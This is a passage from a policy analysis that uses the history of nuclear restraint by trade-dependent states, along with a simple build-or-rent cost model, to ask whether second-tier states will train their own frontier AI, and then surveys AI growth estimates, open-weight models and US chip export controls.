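The countries in the top right are Solingen's best evidence against a simple alliance theory. North Korea had two nuclear-armed allies that had both supported it in war, yet it began its nuclear efforts long before the Soviet collapse left it exposed. Pakistan and Iraq didn't renounce nuclear weapons either, despite commitments from Washington or Moscow. The alliance theory could still hold if these commitments were less reliable than those to Japan and South Korea, which may be true. But we need to judge reliability without looking at who built a bomb,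 or the argument becomes circular.

Argentina and Brazil show that states can give up the nuclear option without a security guarantee, but neither faced a serious enemy. The most informative case would be a threatened state with an internationalizing coalition and no dependable ally. Solingen's list of insecure states that never went nuclear includes Vietnam, which has quarrelled with China for decades and opened its economy from 1986. But Vietnam was far from being able to build a bomb, so its restraint is weak evidence. Taiwan in the 1980s and India in the 1990s are better matches, but Taiwan resumed sensitive nuclear work and India tested nuclear weapons.

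Leaders' statements do little to settle whether the theory is right. In 1974 Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, Pakistan's prime minister, said that if conventional arms satisfied his country's security needs, "we would not hazard our economic future" on a nuclear programme (quoted as an epigraph by Debs and Monteiro). The remark seems to fit Solingen's theory, but Bhutto had already launched the programme and was trying to persuade foreign governments to sell him weapons.

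### India, the hard case

India began to dismantle its controls on trade and investment in 1991. In May 1998, it tested nuclear weapons and declared itself a nuclear power. In 1994, Solingen had cited developments in South Asia as support for her theory, so India's tests were an early chance to check it.

Her critics can make a strong case from India, which tested nuclear weapons while it was opening its economy and defied countries whose capital it needed. The government that carried out the tests went on to open the economy further. The United States and Japan imposed sanctions, but India withstood them, and Washington had lifted most of its own by late 2001. In 2008 the nuclear exporters gave India an exemption that let it buy civilian nuclear technology without joining the NPT. India's growing economy may have weakened the punishment, because other countries wanted access to its market.

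Security could also explain India's nuclear choices. India had fought China and Pakistan, and China had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union, the closest India had to a superpower ally, collapsed the same year the economic reforms started. India's coalition became more outward-looking just as the country lost that protection, and the loss seems to have mattered more.

The best defence of Solingen's theory is that India, with the same neighbours throughout, held back from testing under a reformer and tested under nationalists, as the theory would lead us to expect. Rao's government prepared a test in late 1995 but called it off after American satellites detected the preparations and Washington protested. Accounts of his reasons differ, but one is that he feared sanctions would damage his economic reforms. The nationalist BJP, which a few years earlier had wanted to keep out foreign investment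 and deploy nuclear weapons, won power in March 1998 and tested within two months.

I find this only partly convincing, to put it as a critic might, because Rao also kept the weapons programme alive and ready.

A coalition that saw little value in the bomb would have had less reason to keep funding one. The BJP is also an imperfect example of an inward-looking coalition, because in office it welcomed the foreign investors it had once wanted to keep out. It may still have been an inward-looking party that tolerated the reforms, or it may have become an internationalizing one that tested nuclear weapons anyway. Only the second would count against the theory, and without a measure of the coalition's orientation taken before the May 1998 tests, we have no independent basis for choosing between them.

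India also had unusual starting conditions. It had never joined the NPT, it had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and in the 1990s foreign trade was still a modest part of its economy. The theory claims only to describe probabilities, so one unusual case doesn't refute it. But India shows that a government in the middle of opening its economy that saw a large security benefit in the bomb could go ahead despite expecting penalties.

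### What the statistical studies found

A statistical study can compare far more countries than a historian can. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, built a dataset of 154 countries from 1945 to 2000 and divided the path to the bomb into three stages: exploring the option, pursuing a weapon and acquiring one. They used hazard models, which estimate the chance that a country takes a step in a given year if it hasn't taken it already. Their measure of openness was trade as a share of national output:

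openness = (exports + imports) / GDP

"The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation" found that countries less integrated into the world economy were more likely to move towards nuclear weapons. Economic development, a threatening environment and the lack of a great-power security guarantee also mattered. This appears to support both the economic and the alliance explanations of restraint, since openness and alliances were each associated with restraint after controlling for the other.

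Jo and Gartzke (2007), in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, studied the years 1939 to 1992 and treated having a weapons programme separately from possessing weapons. Security concerns and technological capacity helped explain which states started programmes, and NPT members were less likely to start one. Jo and Gartzke didn't include trade openness among their explanations, so their results neither confirm nor contradict Singh and Way on integration.

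The data behind such studies are less reliable than the models make them appear. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, point out that programmes' start and end dates are ambiguous, and that researchers rarely check whether other plausible dates would change their findings. South Korea's programme could have ended in 1976, when it cancelled the French plant, or several years later under Chun, and Taiwan's could have ended in 1977 or 1988. *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, a later review of the field, also warns that the data may be inaccurate and incomplete, which is unsurprising because governments try to hide their nuclear weapons programmes.

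*Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (Bell 2016) tested 31 variables from the earlier literature with three methods. Extreme bounds analysis reruns a model with many combinations of other variables to see whether a result survives. Cross-validation fits a model to some of the cases and checks how well it predicts the rest. Random forests combine many decision trees to find complicated patterns. Most of the variables did not strongly explain who sought the bomb, and even more failed to improve predictions.

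The nuclear record is hard to draw conclusions from, in large part because it contains so few cases. There are thousands of yearly observations, but only about two dozen states ever had an active nuclear programme with a military side, and ten have built weapons, counting South Africa, which later dismantled its own. Recoding one of those ten changes a tenth of the acquisitions. With 31 possible explanations, many different combinations will fit the record about equally well.

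In *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, Solingen and Malnight (2023) agree with much of Bell's criticism but deny that it damages the coalition theory. None of his 31 variables measured the political strength of coalitions that wanted a more open economy. Trade openness is a poor substitute, they argue, because it measures how much a country trades, not who governs it. Park, for example, adopted his export strategy in 1964, when South Korea still traded very little. Rising trade can also provoke a backlash that strengthens the inward-looking side.

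Trade openness can't stand in for a coalition, so Bell's weak results don't refute Solingen's theory, and Singh and Way's favourable result doesn't support it. That leaves the case histories as evidence. Solingen and Malnight say these show a strong link, in timing as well as cause, between decisions since the 1970s to abandon nuclear weapons and decisions to embrace the world economy. The timing fits Argentina and Brazil. But South Korea and Taiwan turned to exports years before their nuclear programmes ended, and South Korea did so before its weapons programme began.

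Selection effects make the record even harder to interpret. If Miller is right, the states most afraid of penalties never started a programme, so they don't appear among the cases where sanctions worked, and studying only the states that did start one would underestimate the effect of economic pressure. Solingen notes that governments may have joined the NPT because they had already decided against the bomb, in which case the treaty didn't cause that decision. Trade may not have caused restraint either, because a government that wanted good relations with Washington could choose both open markets and nuclear restraint for that reason.

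### What survives for AI

Economic integration could have caused nuclear restraint directly, allowed outside pressure to work, or simply been common among states allied with the United States. The evidence supports some of these explanations better than others.

The evidence that integration independently causes nuclear restraint is strongest in Argentina and Brazil, where reformers had domestic reasons to cut nuclear programmes and little reason to fear an attack. It is weaker where leaders felt threatened. Park started a programme in South Korea while running an export economy, Taiwan resumed its programme, and India carried out nuclear tests. If this weak version of the theory carried over to AI, governments might stay out of the race on their own, but only where they saw little security value in a frontier model and where building one would hurt the coalition in power.

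The record gives more support to the view that integration made outside pressure work. South Korea and Taiwan gave way because the United States threatened things their governments needed, many of them economic. North Korea had far less to lose. On this reading, though, dependence restrains a state only when a powerful state uses it as leverage. The powerful state has to want restraint and be willing to give something up for it, and Anderson and colleagues add that the target must have no alternative partners. In 2014 the United States wanted Vietnam to make a binding promise not to enrich uranium, but had to accept a non-binding statement because Japan and Russia were prepared to sell Vietnam reactors on easier terms.

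For AI, this would make the policies of Washington and Beijing more important than how much Seoul or Singapore trades. A trade-dependent state might give up a frontier programme under pressure from a supplier it couldn't replace, but it would be much less likely to do so if the leading powers encouraged its programme or competed to supply it.

It's also possible that alliances explain nearly all of the nuclear restraint and that trade merely accompanied them. Japan's case doesn't rule this out, and South Korea's renewed interest in the bomb gives it some support. The AI equivalent would be a state that builds no frontier model because it trusts an ally to supply one, much as Japan trusted the American nuclear umbrella. That restraint would last only as long as the trust did, and it wouldn't extend to states without such an ally, however much they traded.

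The second interpretation, that integration made pressure work, seems to fit the most cases. It explains why Park and the KMT backed down without assuming they never wanted a bomb, and it is consistent with India's case, since India had less to lose and faced penalties that soon faded. But it narrows the first premise to the claim that integration made some second-tier states easier to stop when a powerful partner tried.

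## When AI-driven growth gives a state a reason to build

Argentina's reformers could give up the option of building a nuclear warhead without losing any economic output, so nuclear restraint was easy for a coalition that relied on growth. Frontier AI looks very different. Programmers and call centres already use it to get more done, and if the models keep improving, they could raise output across most of the economy. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) points out that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and that the bomb is still the most important use of nuclear fission. AI has uses in almost every sector, most of them commercial.

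If internationalizing coalitions care mainly about growth, the nuclear theory seems to predict that they will race for AI rather than hold back. A government that depends on foreign markets has the most to lose if its firms fall behind. On this view, South Korea stopped pursuing nuclear weapons for the sake of growth and will race for AI for the same reason.

This objection shows that integrated states have a strong reason to want AI, but not that they have a reason to build it, since a country can get a lot of growth from technology it buys from someone else.

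### Using a model and owning one

The gain from use is the extra output a state gets from using frontier AI, whoever built it. If a Dutch insurer settles claims faster with an American model, Dutch output rises by about as much as it would with a Dutch model. The gain from ownership is the extra output a state gets only if the frontier model is its own. It includes profits that would otherwise go abroad and any benefit other local firms get from having the developers nearby.

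If a state can count on access to foreign models, its only reason to build its own is the gain from ownership. If it can't, it also has a reason to build so that it would keep the gain from use if a foreign supplier cut it off.

South Korea made a comparable choice when it gave up its nuclear weapons program and kept its civilian reactors. The growth objection is therefore weaker than it looks, at least for states that can rent frontier AI instead of building it.

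### When building pays

A simple condition shows how these gains combine. It is the report's own illustration, and the numbers are invented. All the amounts are per year, for a state whose output is 1,000:

- u is the gain from use
- b is the gain from ownership
- a is the chance of keeping access to foreign models
- q is the chance that a national programme succeeds
- c is the programme's cost
- s is the penalty that partners impose for building

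A state that abstains can expect a gain of au. A state that builds has a chance q of succeeding, and then it gets u + b whatever foreign suppliers do. If it fails, it still depends on them and can expect au. Either way it pays c + s. Its expected gain is therefore

q(u + b) + (1 − q)au − c − s

Subtracting au, which it could have had by abstaining, shows that building pays if

q[(1 − a)u + b] > c + s

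The left side is G from the earlier inequality, the growth that the state could get only from a programme. The programme's cost c is part of D, and s is P expressed in money.

Suppose u = 30, b = 5, q = 0.2, c = 3 and s = 0. With money in billions of dollars, this would be a state with a trillion-dollar economy considering a $3 billion annual programme that has a one-in-five chance of success. If the chance of keeping access is 0.9, the left side is 0.2 × (3 + 5) = 1.6, which is less than 3, so the state abstains. If the chance of keeping access is 0.5, the left side is 0.2 × (15 + 5) = 4, so the state builds unless partners impose a penalty greater than 1. With no penalty, the state builds when the chance of keeping access falls below two-thirds.

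In the first case, the state abstains even though AI adds 3% to its output and nobody punishes it for building. With perfectly secure access, the gain from use would drop out of the condition, and ownership would have to be worth more than 15 a year to justify the programme. At a = 0.9, the state would build if it thought its programme had more than a 37.5% chance of success. The same condition could therefore favour building in South Korea, which already has model developers, and renting in the Netherlands.

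For the bomb, u and b are both zero, because neither using nor owning a warhead adds to output. The left side is then zero whatever the values of a and q, so any penalty is enough to make the state abstain. This is Solingen's "little inherent benefit" in arithmetic form. With AI, a penalty may have to outweigh growth, although in the second case just over 0.1% of output would be enough. Whether trading partners would impose even that much is a separate question.

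### What the condition leaves out

The condition counts only output, so it ignores security and prestige, which mattered a great deal in the nuclear cases. The same formula can describe those cases if u stands for protection and a for the reliability of an ally. Park's interest in a bomb grew when the United States withdrew a division from South Korea, as we would expect from a fall in a. A frontier model with military uses would add to the left side in the same way. A government might trust an American company to keep selling it office software but doubt that Washington would share the best tools for cyberwarfare.

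Accidents are also missing. A national programme could produce a model that causes serious harm, and that risk belongs with the costs on the right side. But much of the harm might fall on other countries, so a government thinking only of its own output would probably give the risk too little weight.

The condition also assumes that building has no effect on access, which may be its least realistic part. Suppose foreign suppliers resent the programme and the chance of keeping access falls from 0.9 to 0.7. In the four cases out of five where the programme fails, the state is then more likely to lose access. This adds an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.2 × 30 = 4.8, which is more than the programme itself costs.

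A programme could also make suppliers more eager to keep the state as a customer. If it raised the chance of keeping access from 0.9 to 1, the left side would rise by 2.4, to 4. The state should then fund the programme even if it expects it to fail, because the attempt gives the state bargaining power. South Korean talk of nuclear weapons may have worked a little like this before the United States agreed to closer consultation in 2023.

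### How much AI adds to output

Estimates of the gain from using AI vary widely. A January 2026 report by White House economists, covered in Anews' *Artificial intelligence could lift GDP between 1% to 45%* (2026), cites studies that put AI's effect on the level of GDP at between 1% and more than 45%.

The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of AI-driven growth is at the low end because he thinks most of the tasks AI can affect are either low in value or can't yet be automated reliably. He combines the share of tasks that AI can affect with the savings on those tasks, and expects GDP to be 0.93–1.16% higher after ten years, or up to 1.56% higher if there is a large investment boom. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes these figures beside a Goldman Sachs estimate of 7%.

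*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses a similar method and gets about 20%. It multiplies the share of tasks that AI can automate (19.9%) by the average productivity gain on those tasks (175.1%) and by labour's share of costs (57%). It projects the 175.1% from a gain of about 81% by assuming that task time falls by 8% a year for five years.

That estimate is probably too high even if the projection is right. The method uses the percentage saved in cost, and a worker who becomes 175% more productive finishes the task in about 36% of the time, which saves 64%. With 64%, the same formula gives a gain of about 7%.

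The OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief fall in between. They estimated gains for individual workers and firms, assigned them to sectors, and added them up using a model of how sectors buy from each other. They expect AI to raise annual productivity growth by 0.25–0.6 percentage points for ten years, according to the survey of estimates in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026). The Penn Wharton Budget Model's estimate, a 1.5% gain by 2035, is closer to Acemoglu's.

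The next table puts these estimates into the condition, keeping b, q, c and s unchanged and treating a productivity gain as an equal gain in output.

| Estimate | Gain after about ten years | u | Building pays if the chance of keeping access is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, no investment boom | about 1% | 10 | never pays |
| Penn Wharton | 1.5% | 15 | 33% |
| OECD economists | about 2.5–6% | 25–60 | 60–83% |
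| Goldman Sachs | 7% | 70 | 86% |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | about 20% | 200 | 95% |

In this example, a government that accepts Acemoglu's estimate has no reason to build for the sake of growth, even if it is certain to lose access. A government that accepts the highest estimate should build if it thinks the chance of being cut off is greater than one in twenty. Two governments that trust the same American supplier equally could therefore make opposite choices because they expect different amounts of growth from AI.

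Some forecasts exceed this range. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested that growth could reach 30% a year by the end of the decade. Skeptics usually reply that AI can't do everything. If a product needs several steps in fixed proportions and AI makes half of them free, its cost falls by half at most, however good the AI becomes. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews growth models by Charles Jones and others in which such "weak links" slow the whole economy. It also mentions a 2026 model in which growth still takes off if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

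Most experts expect far more ordinary growth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, forecasters with good records and the general public to forecast US economic growth. The median forecast in every group was 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% in a typical medium-run official or private forecast. If AI explained the whole difference, it would add about 5% to output after ten years.

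Even if AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues forecast growth of only 3.5% a year. The experts' long-run forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Governments could therefore see the same models improve and still disagree about how much their own economies would gain.

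Economic statistics have not settled the matter either. In April 2026 the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said that productivity gains from AI were not yet visible across whole economies (Lokmat Times, 2026). The IMF's later annual report was slightly more positive and suggested that faster American productivity growth "may in part" reflect early adoption, according to Gulf News' *IMF says AI could transform economic policy*. The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* reported that banks were forecasting American growth of 1.9–2.5% for 2027, so they weren't expecting a take-off.

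AI could still produce a large gain later, because firms take years to reorganize around a new technology, but a government deciding now would be acting on a forecast. Most of the estimates are for the United States, the OECD or the whole world, and a particular second-tier state could do better or worse. The World Bank (2026) warns that economies without the necessary digital and institutional foundations risk falling behind, which is a smaller worry for Japan or the Netherlands than for most countries.

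### Why spreading AI may matter more than inventing it

In *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) makes a historical case for paying more attention to the use of technology than to its invention. He argues that technologies with uses across the economy bring benefits slowly, as one sector after another adopts them, so the countries that gain most are those that spread them widely. He criticizes the standard view that a country rises by dominating a new industry, such as chemicals or semiconductors, and collecting the profits.

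In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States was better at spreading machine tools and mechanical engineering through its industries. Ding told Stanford HAI that Germany was much slower to standardize good practice in mechanical engineering. He thinks the number of engineers mattered less than how well they were connected to each other and to people in other fields. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (2024), the IMF's review of Ding's book, lists consumer electronics among the industries the standard view treats as decisive. Japan became a leader in that industry without overtaking the United States.

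If Ding is right about AI, u is large and depends heavily on what a country does at home, while b matters much less. A national model would then also look more expensive, because the government could spend the same money on training and adoption. In the example with a = 0.9, spending 3 a year on adoption would pay for itself if it raised the gain from use by about a ninth. That seems easier to achieve than building a frontier model, which has a one-in-five chance of success.

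*Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) reports similar views from an IMF workshop. The price of running certain frontier models had fallen by more than 99%, yet participants thought regulation, organizational inertia and mistrust were still holding back adoption. A national model wouldn't obviously fix any of these, although some public bodies might trust one more than a foreign product.

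A factory that bought American machine tools could keep using them after a quarrel with the United States, but a business that rents an American model over the internet can lose access in a day. Ding's historical cases therefore provide a lot of evidence about the size of u but rather little about a. They are most useful for understanding AI if a country can obtain a model that its supplier can't take back.

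### Open-weight models and the value of ownership

Such models exist. Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was 8 points on its Capabilities Index, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

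Other tests show longer delays. In July 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. CAISI had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. This suggests that public tests somewhat overstate open models' abilities.

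Even a delay of eight or ten months changes the condition, because a state that loses access to foreign companies' closed models no longer goes back to having no AI. If open-weight models preserve a share f of the gain from use, the condition becomes

q[(1 − a)(1 − f)u + b] > c + s

With a = 0.5 and f = 0.8, the left side falls from 4 to 1.6, and the state abstains. It would still abstain if open-weight models preserved just over a third of the gain. They seem likely to preserve that much if Ding is right about how slowly technologies spread, since a firm that needs three years to reorganize loses little by using a model that is months old. AI Frontiers argues that the value of AI rises gradually with its performance, whereas even an old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position.

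This fallback has weaknesses. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and if a developer stops releasing new ones, its users' models will go out of date. There is at least one other source, since PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that the French firm Mistral has also released the weights of its Large 4. Open-weight models also need a lot of hardware. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a recommended setup for Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 64 or more AI chips, and Mozilla calls the model open but says most people who have it can't run it. A government could easily afford 64 chips, but serving a whole economy would take far more, and those chips come through the same chokepoints as everyone else's.

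A four-month lead could also come to matter more. AI Frontiers concedes that a future breakthrough might give whoever makes it a lasting advantage. If so, f would fall sharply and the old comparison with the bomb would be more plausible. Governments that expect such a breakthrough have a reason to build regardless of the ordinary growth estimates.

Open-weight models also reduce the gain from ownership. A national programme that is six months behind the frontier has to compete with models that anyone can download. It might still win customers who need a local language or distrust foreign suppliers, but it can't charge them much more than the cost of running the free alternative. In terms of the condition, such a programme would provide insurance but almost none of b.

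### Who earns the profits

Profits are different for the most advanced models. Tom's Hardware cites a Linux Foundation finding that closed providers took 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, between May and September 2025. That share may have fallen since, because many of the strongest open-weight models came out later. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that models such as Kimi K3 can now do many of the coding tasks that took Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion.

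That $65 billion is the best argument for a large b. In the example's trillion-dollar economy, a company with Anthropic's revenue would be worth up to 65 a year. At a = 0.9, the left side would then be 0.2 × (3 + 65) = 13.6, and building would easily pay. A government that believes it can produce the next Anthropic would therefore have a reason to build even if it didn't fear losing access to the current one.

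But the figure exaggerates the gain, because AI companies spend much of their revenue on chips and computing, which most countries would have to import. Many of the engineers would also have had well-paid jobs elsewhere in the economy. And a programme costing $3 billion a year is unlikely to have a one-in-five chance of creating a company on that scale. The IMF workshop described the market as tending towards "winner-take-most", which makes b very large for a few developers and close to zero for the rest, so it is sensible to assume a small b for most second-tier states.

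Profits from chips don't depend on owning a model. Roughly three-quarters of the cost of an AI data centre is computer equipment, much of it made in Asia, according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*. GDP subtracts imports, so American spending on imported equipment adds to output in the countries that make it. Economists at Goldman Sachs concluded that AI investment made "basically zero" difference to American growth in 2025, but the IMF put the contribution at about half a percentage point. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) agrees that imported hardware makes the contribution smaller than headline figures suggest.

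Some of the boom's benefits therefore go to Taiwan and South Korea even if neither trains a frontier model. It is less clear how much of the money becomes profit there and how much stays with Nvidia and other American designers. This income belongs in neither u nor b, because a supplier earns it when other countries decide to race. It gives Taiwan a reason to want others to keep building models, but no reason to build its own.

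### What a general limit would cost

So far, the alternative to building has been to abstain and rent models that keep improving. In the original example with a = 0.9, building would cost 3 and bring an expected 1.6, so the state is better off by 1.4 if it abstains.

A general limit would be different because it would stop the rented models from improving too. It would also ban open-weight models above the ceiling, so the fallback would stop improving as well. The state would keep the benefit of existing models but lose whatever later ones would have added.

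The formula in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* gives a rough estimate of how much output would be lost if AI stopped improving. If the productivity gain from AI stayed at its starting level of 81% instead of reaching the projected 175%, output would rise by about 9% instead of 20%. If the formula uses cost savings in place of productivity gains, output would rise by about 5% instead of 7%. Capping AI at its starting ability would therefore remove roughly 30% to 55% of the gain from using it.

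On the cautious assumption that u falls by a third, it would drop from 30 to 20. A state with a 0.9 chance of keeping access would then lose 0.9 × 10 = 9 a year, compared with the 1.4 it would have saved by abstaining alone. A chip exporter would also lose sales. Under Acemoglu's estimate, which puts u at 10, the state would lose only 3 from the same one-third fall, and perhaps less, because his estimate is based mostly on what AI can already do.

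So a state that only uses AI may willingly abstain from building it and still oppose a general limit. It could reasonably support the limit if it feared accidents enough. A loss of 9 a year would be worth accepting if the limit removed a 1% yearly chance of a disaster costing more than 900, nearly a full year's output. Abstaining alone would barely reduce that risk, because developers in the United States and China would still be training the models most likely to cause the disaster.

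## Whether trading partners punish or reward the pursuit of frontier AI

A fairly small penalty could keep many states out of the frontier race. In the earlier example, a penalty of just over 0.1% of output was enough. The United States could impose far more than that on most second-tier states, because its export rules cover the chips they would train on. At the end of 2026, it was using those rules to penalize partners that let Chinese companies access American chips, rather than to keep partners out of the race. Other American policies rewarded partners that invested in AI on American terms.

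### American chip controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Under the foreign direct product rule, it also claims authority over chips that never enter the United States, such as those TSMC makes in Taiwan, if they were made with American technology.

The Biden administration came close to limiting its partners as well. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 let 18 close allies, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, buy chips almost freely. It capped most other countries, including Singapore and the UAE, at a default of roughly 50,000 H100s each over three years. The cap applied regardless of how a country planned to use the chips, so a Singaporean frontier programme would soon have reached it.

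The rule never took effect in practice. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, amid protests from industry and American partners. The administration formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026. Buyers had to adapt when nuclear exporters tightened their rules after 1974, but in this case the sellers agreed with the buyers' complaints and the ceiling was removed.

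Policy towards China has also moved back and forth. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weakened chip designed for that market, then allowed sales again that summer. In December it agreed to sales of the stronger H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. In November 2026 the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because they were trying to develop their own chips.

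A Chinese company could also rent chips that it couldn't import. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau released a rule on 15 November to stop this (BIS, 2026). Anyone who knowingly supplies controlled chips to a data centre anywhere now needs a licence if the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of peak speed, that many chips would take more than two years to repeat GPT-4's estimated training run. Chinese companies can therefore still rent small amounts of computing power, but not enough to train a frontier model.

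The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which Washington considers likely routes for smuggling. Washington can add more countries (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). It also threatens import restrictions and blacklisting where governments tolerate evasion.

These are serious penalties for trading states, but none depends on whether the state trains its own models. Another law-firm analysis, Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), stresses that the data-centre licence depends on the end customer and that the rule does not ban American chips in allied countries. A Dutch company could train a frontier model on thousands of these chips without this licence, as long as the work wasn't for a Chinese company.

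### Chips for the Gulf states

The UAE had to reassure the US government about its ties to China before it could buy chips in large numbers. G42, the country's main AI company, sold its Chinese investments and removed Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the two governments announced a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to align its security rules with American ones and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

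In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, or their equivalent, to G42 and the same number to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements.

G42 develops its own language models, and Abu Dhabi's government funds another developer. Neither had to stop developing models to get the chips. The US government wanted to keep the chips from China and attract Gulf investment, and it was willing to strengthen an ambitious buyer to get both. The closest nuclear parallel would be an exporter that sold a country enrichment equipment in return for investment and a promise not to resell it.

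### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica is an American-led group of countries that aims to secure the supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Its founding *Pax Silica Declaration* of December 2025 calls AI "a transformative force for our long-term prosperity" and predicts that growth will reach every level of the supply chain. The South Korean broadcaster KBS World reported that the Netherlands and the UAE attended the first summit without signing. Both were members by June 2026, when The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed them alongside Germany, Sweden and the EU.

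Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, the official in charge, said in remarks published by the Hudson Institute that the United States would win the AI race by making the best technology, securing the supply chain and making "American-led systems" the default around the world. He doesn't present the group as a way to slow AI development. Making American-led systems the default gives the United States a reason to prefer partners who rent American models over partners who compete with them. So far it has encouraged this by offering access and investment.

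On 15 November 2026, ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. The text, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces, uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence". Its main points are:

- Economic security is "fundamental to national security".
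- Countries should reduce excessive dependencies by using diversified and trusted suppliers.
- Signatories will coordinate against economic coercion and practices that distort markets.
- They will cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies" to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, which leaves each country with its own laws.
- Working groups will pursue growth led by AI, as well as security.

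The declaration counts a technology as sensitive if its theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors "a meaningful military or intelligence advantage", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks*. One of the five proposed working groups covers "pro-innovation policy frameworks" and another covers AI adoption in key sectors. Signatories commit to keeping technology from adversaries, but not to limiting what they build themselves.

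Anews reported that Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign within days. The Free Press Journal's *India Enters 10-Nation AI Security Alliance Led By US* (2026) later listed only the original ten signatories, and none of the four, including the Netherlands, where ASML is based, appears to have joined this particular pledge since. The delay alone isn't evidence of reluctance, since approval in Brussels can take time.

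The new export rule, which BIS released the same day, covered Singapore even though it had signed. The government responded by offering more cooperation. In The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*, two ministries said they were exploring "trusted access" for Singaporean companies. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to facilitate American checks on how companies in Singapore used their chips, according to the news aggregator Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Malaysia, which hadn't signed, also told its data centres to comply.

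The rule still makes a Singaporean frontier model harder to build. Exporters who file reports can ship chips to a company with an American parent without the country licence, so an American cloud company in Singapore can get them more easily than a local developer can. This raises c, the cost of a national programme in the earlier condition, and makes renting more attractive. The effect is an unintended result of an anti-smuggling rule, but an internationalizing government would still have to take it into account.

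### Dutch and Japanese limits on chipmaking tools

The Netherlands and Japan, which have given up sales to China under American pressure, are the best-known examples of economically integrated states restricting supply. The Dutch case began in 2018, when the government licensed ASML to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese chipmaker. American officials lobbied against the sale, and the government let the licence lapse in 2019. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

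In October 2022 the United States stopped its chip-equipment makers from supplying China's advanced chip plants. Those companies complained that Dutch and Japanese competitors would take their business, so Washington asked both governments to impose similar limits. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but never published it. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment that July. In September the Netherlands did the same for ASML's better immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use an older technology than EUV but can still make fairly advanced chips. Neither government named China in its rules.

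The United States then asked for more controls, and in October 2023 it used its own regulations to restrict two older ASML models. A year later the Dutch government brought them under its own licensing, which gave it back the formal decision but didn't change the result much. When the United States widened its controls on foreign-made tools in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan because they already had similar rules.

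Despite these limits, ASML's sales in China rose from about €3 billion in 2022 to about €10 billion in 2024, because Chinese chipmakers bought large numbers of the machines they could still get. The limits cost ASML some sales growth, but the Dutch government never had to explain a collapse in sales to the company's workers and shareholders.

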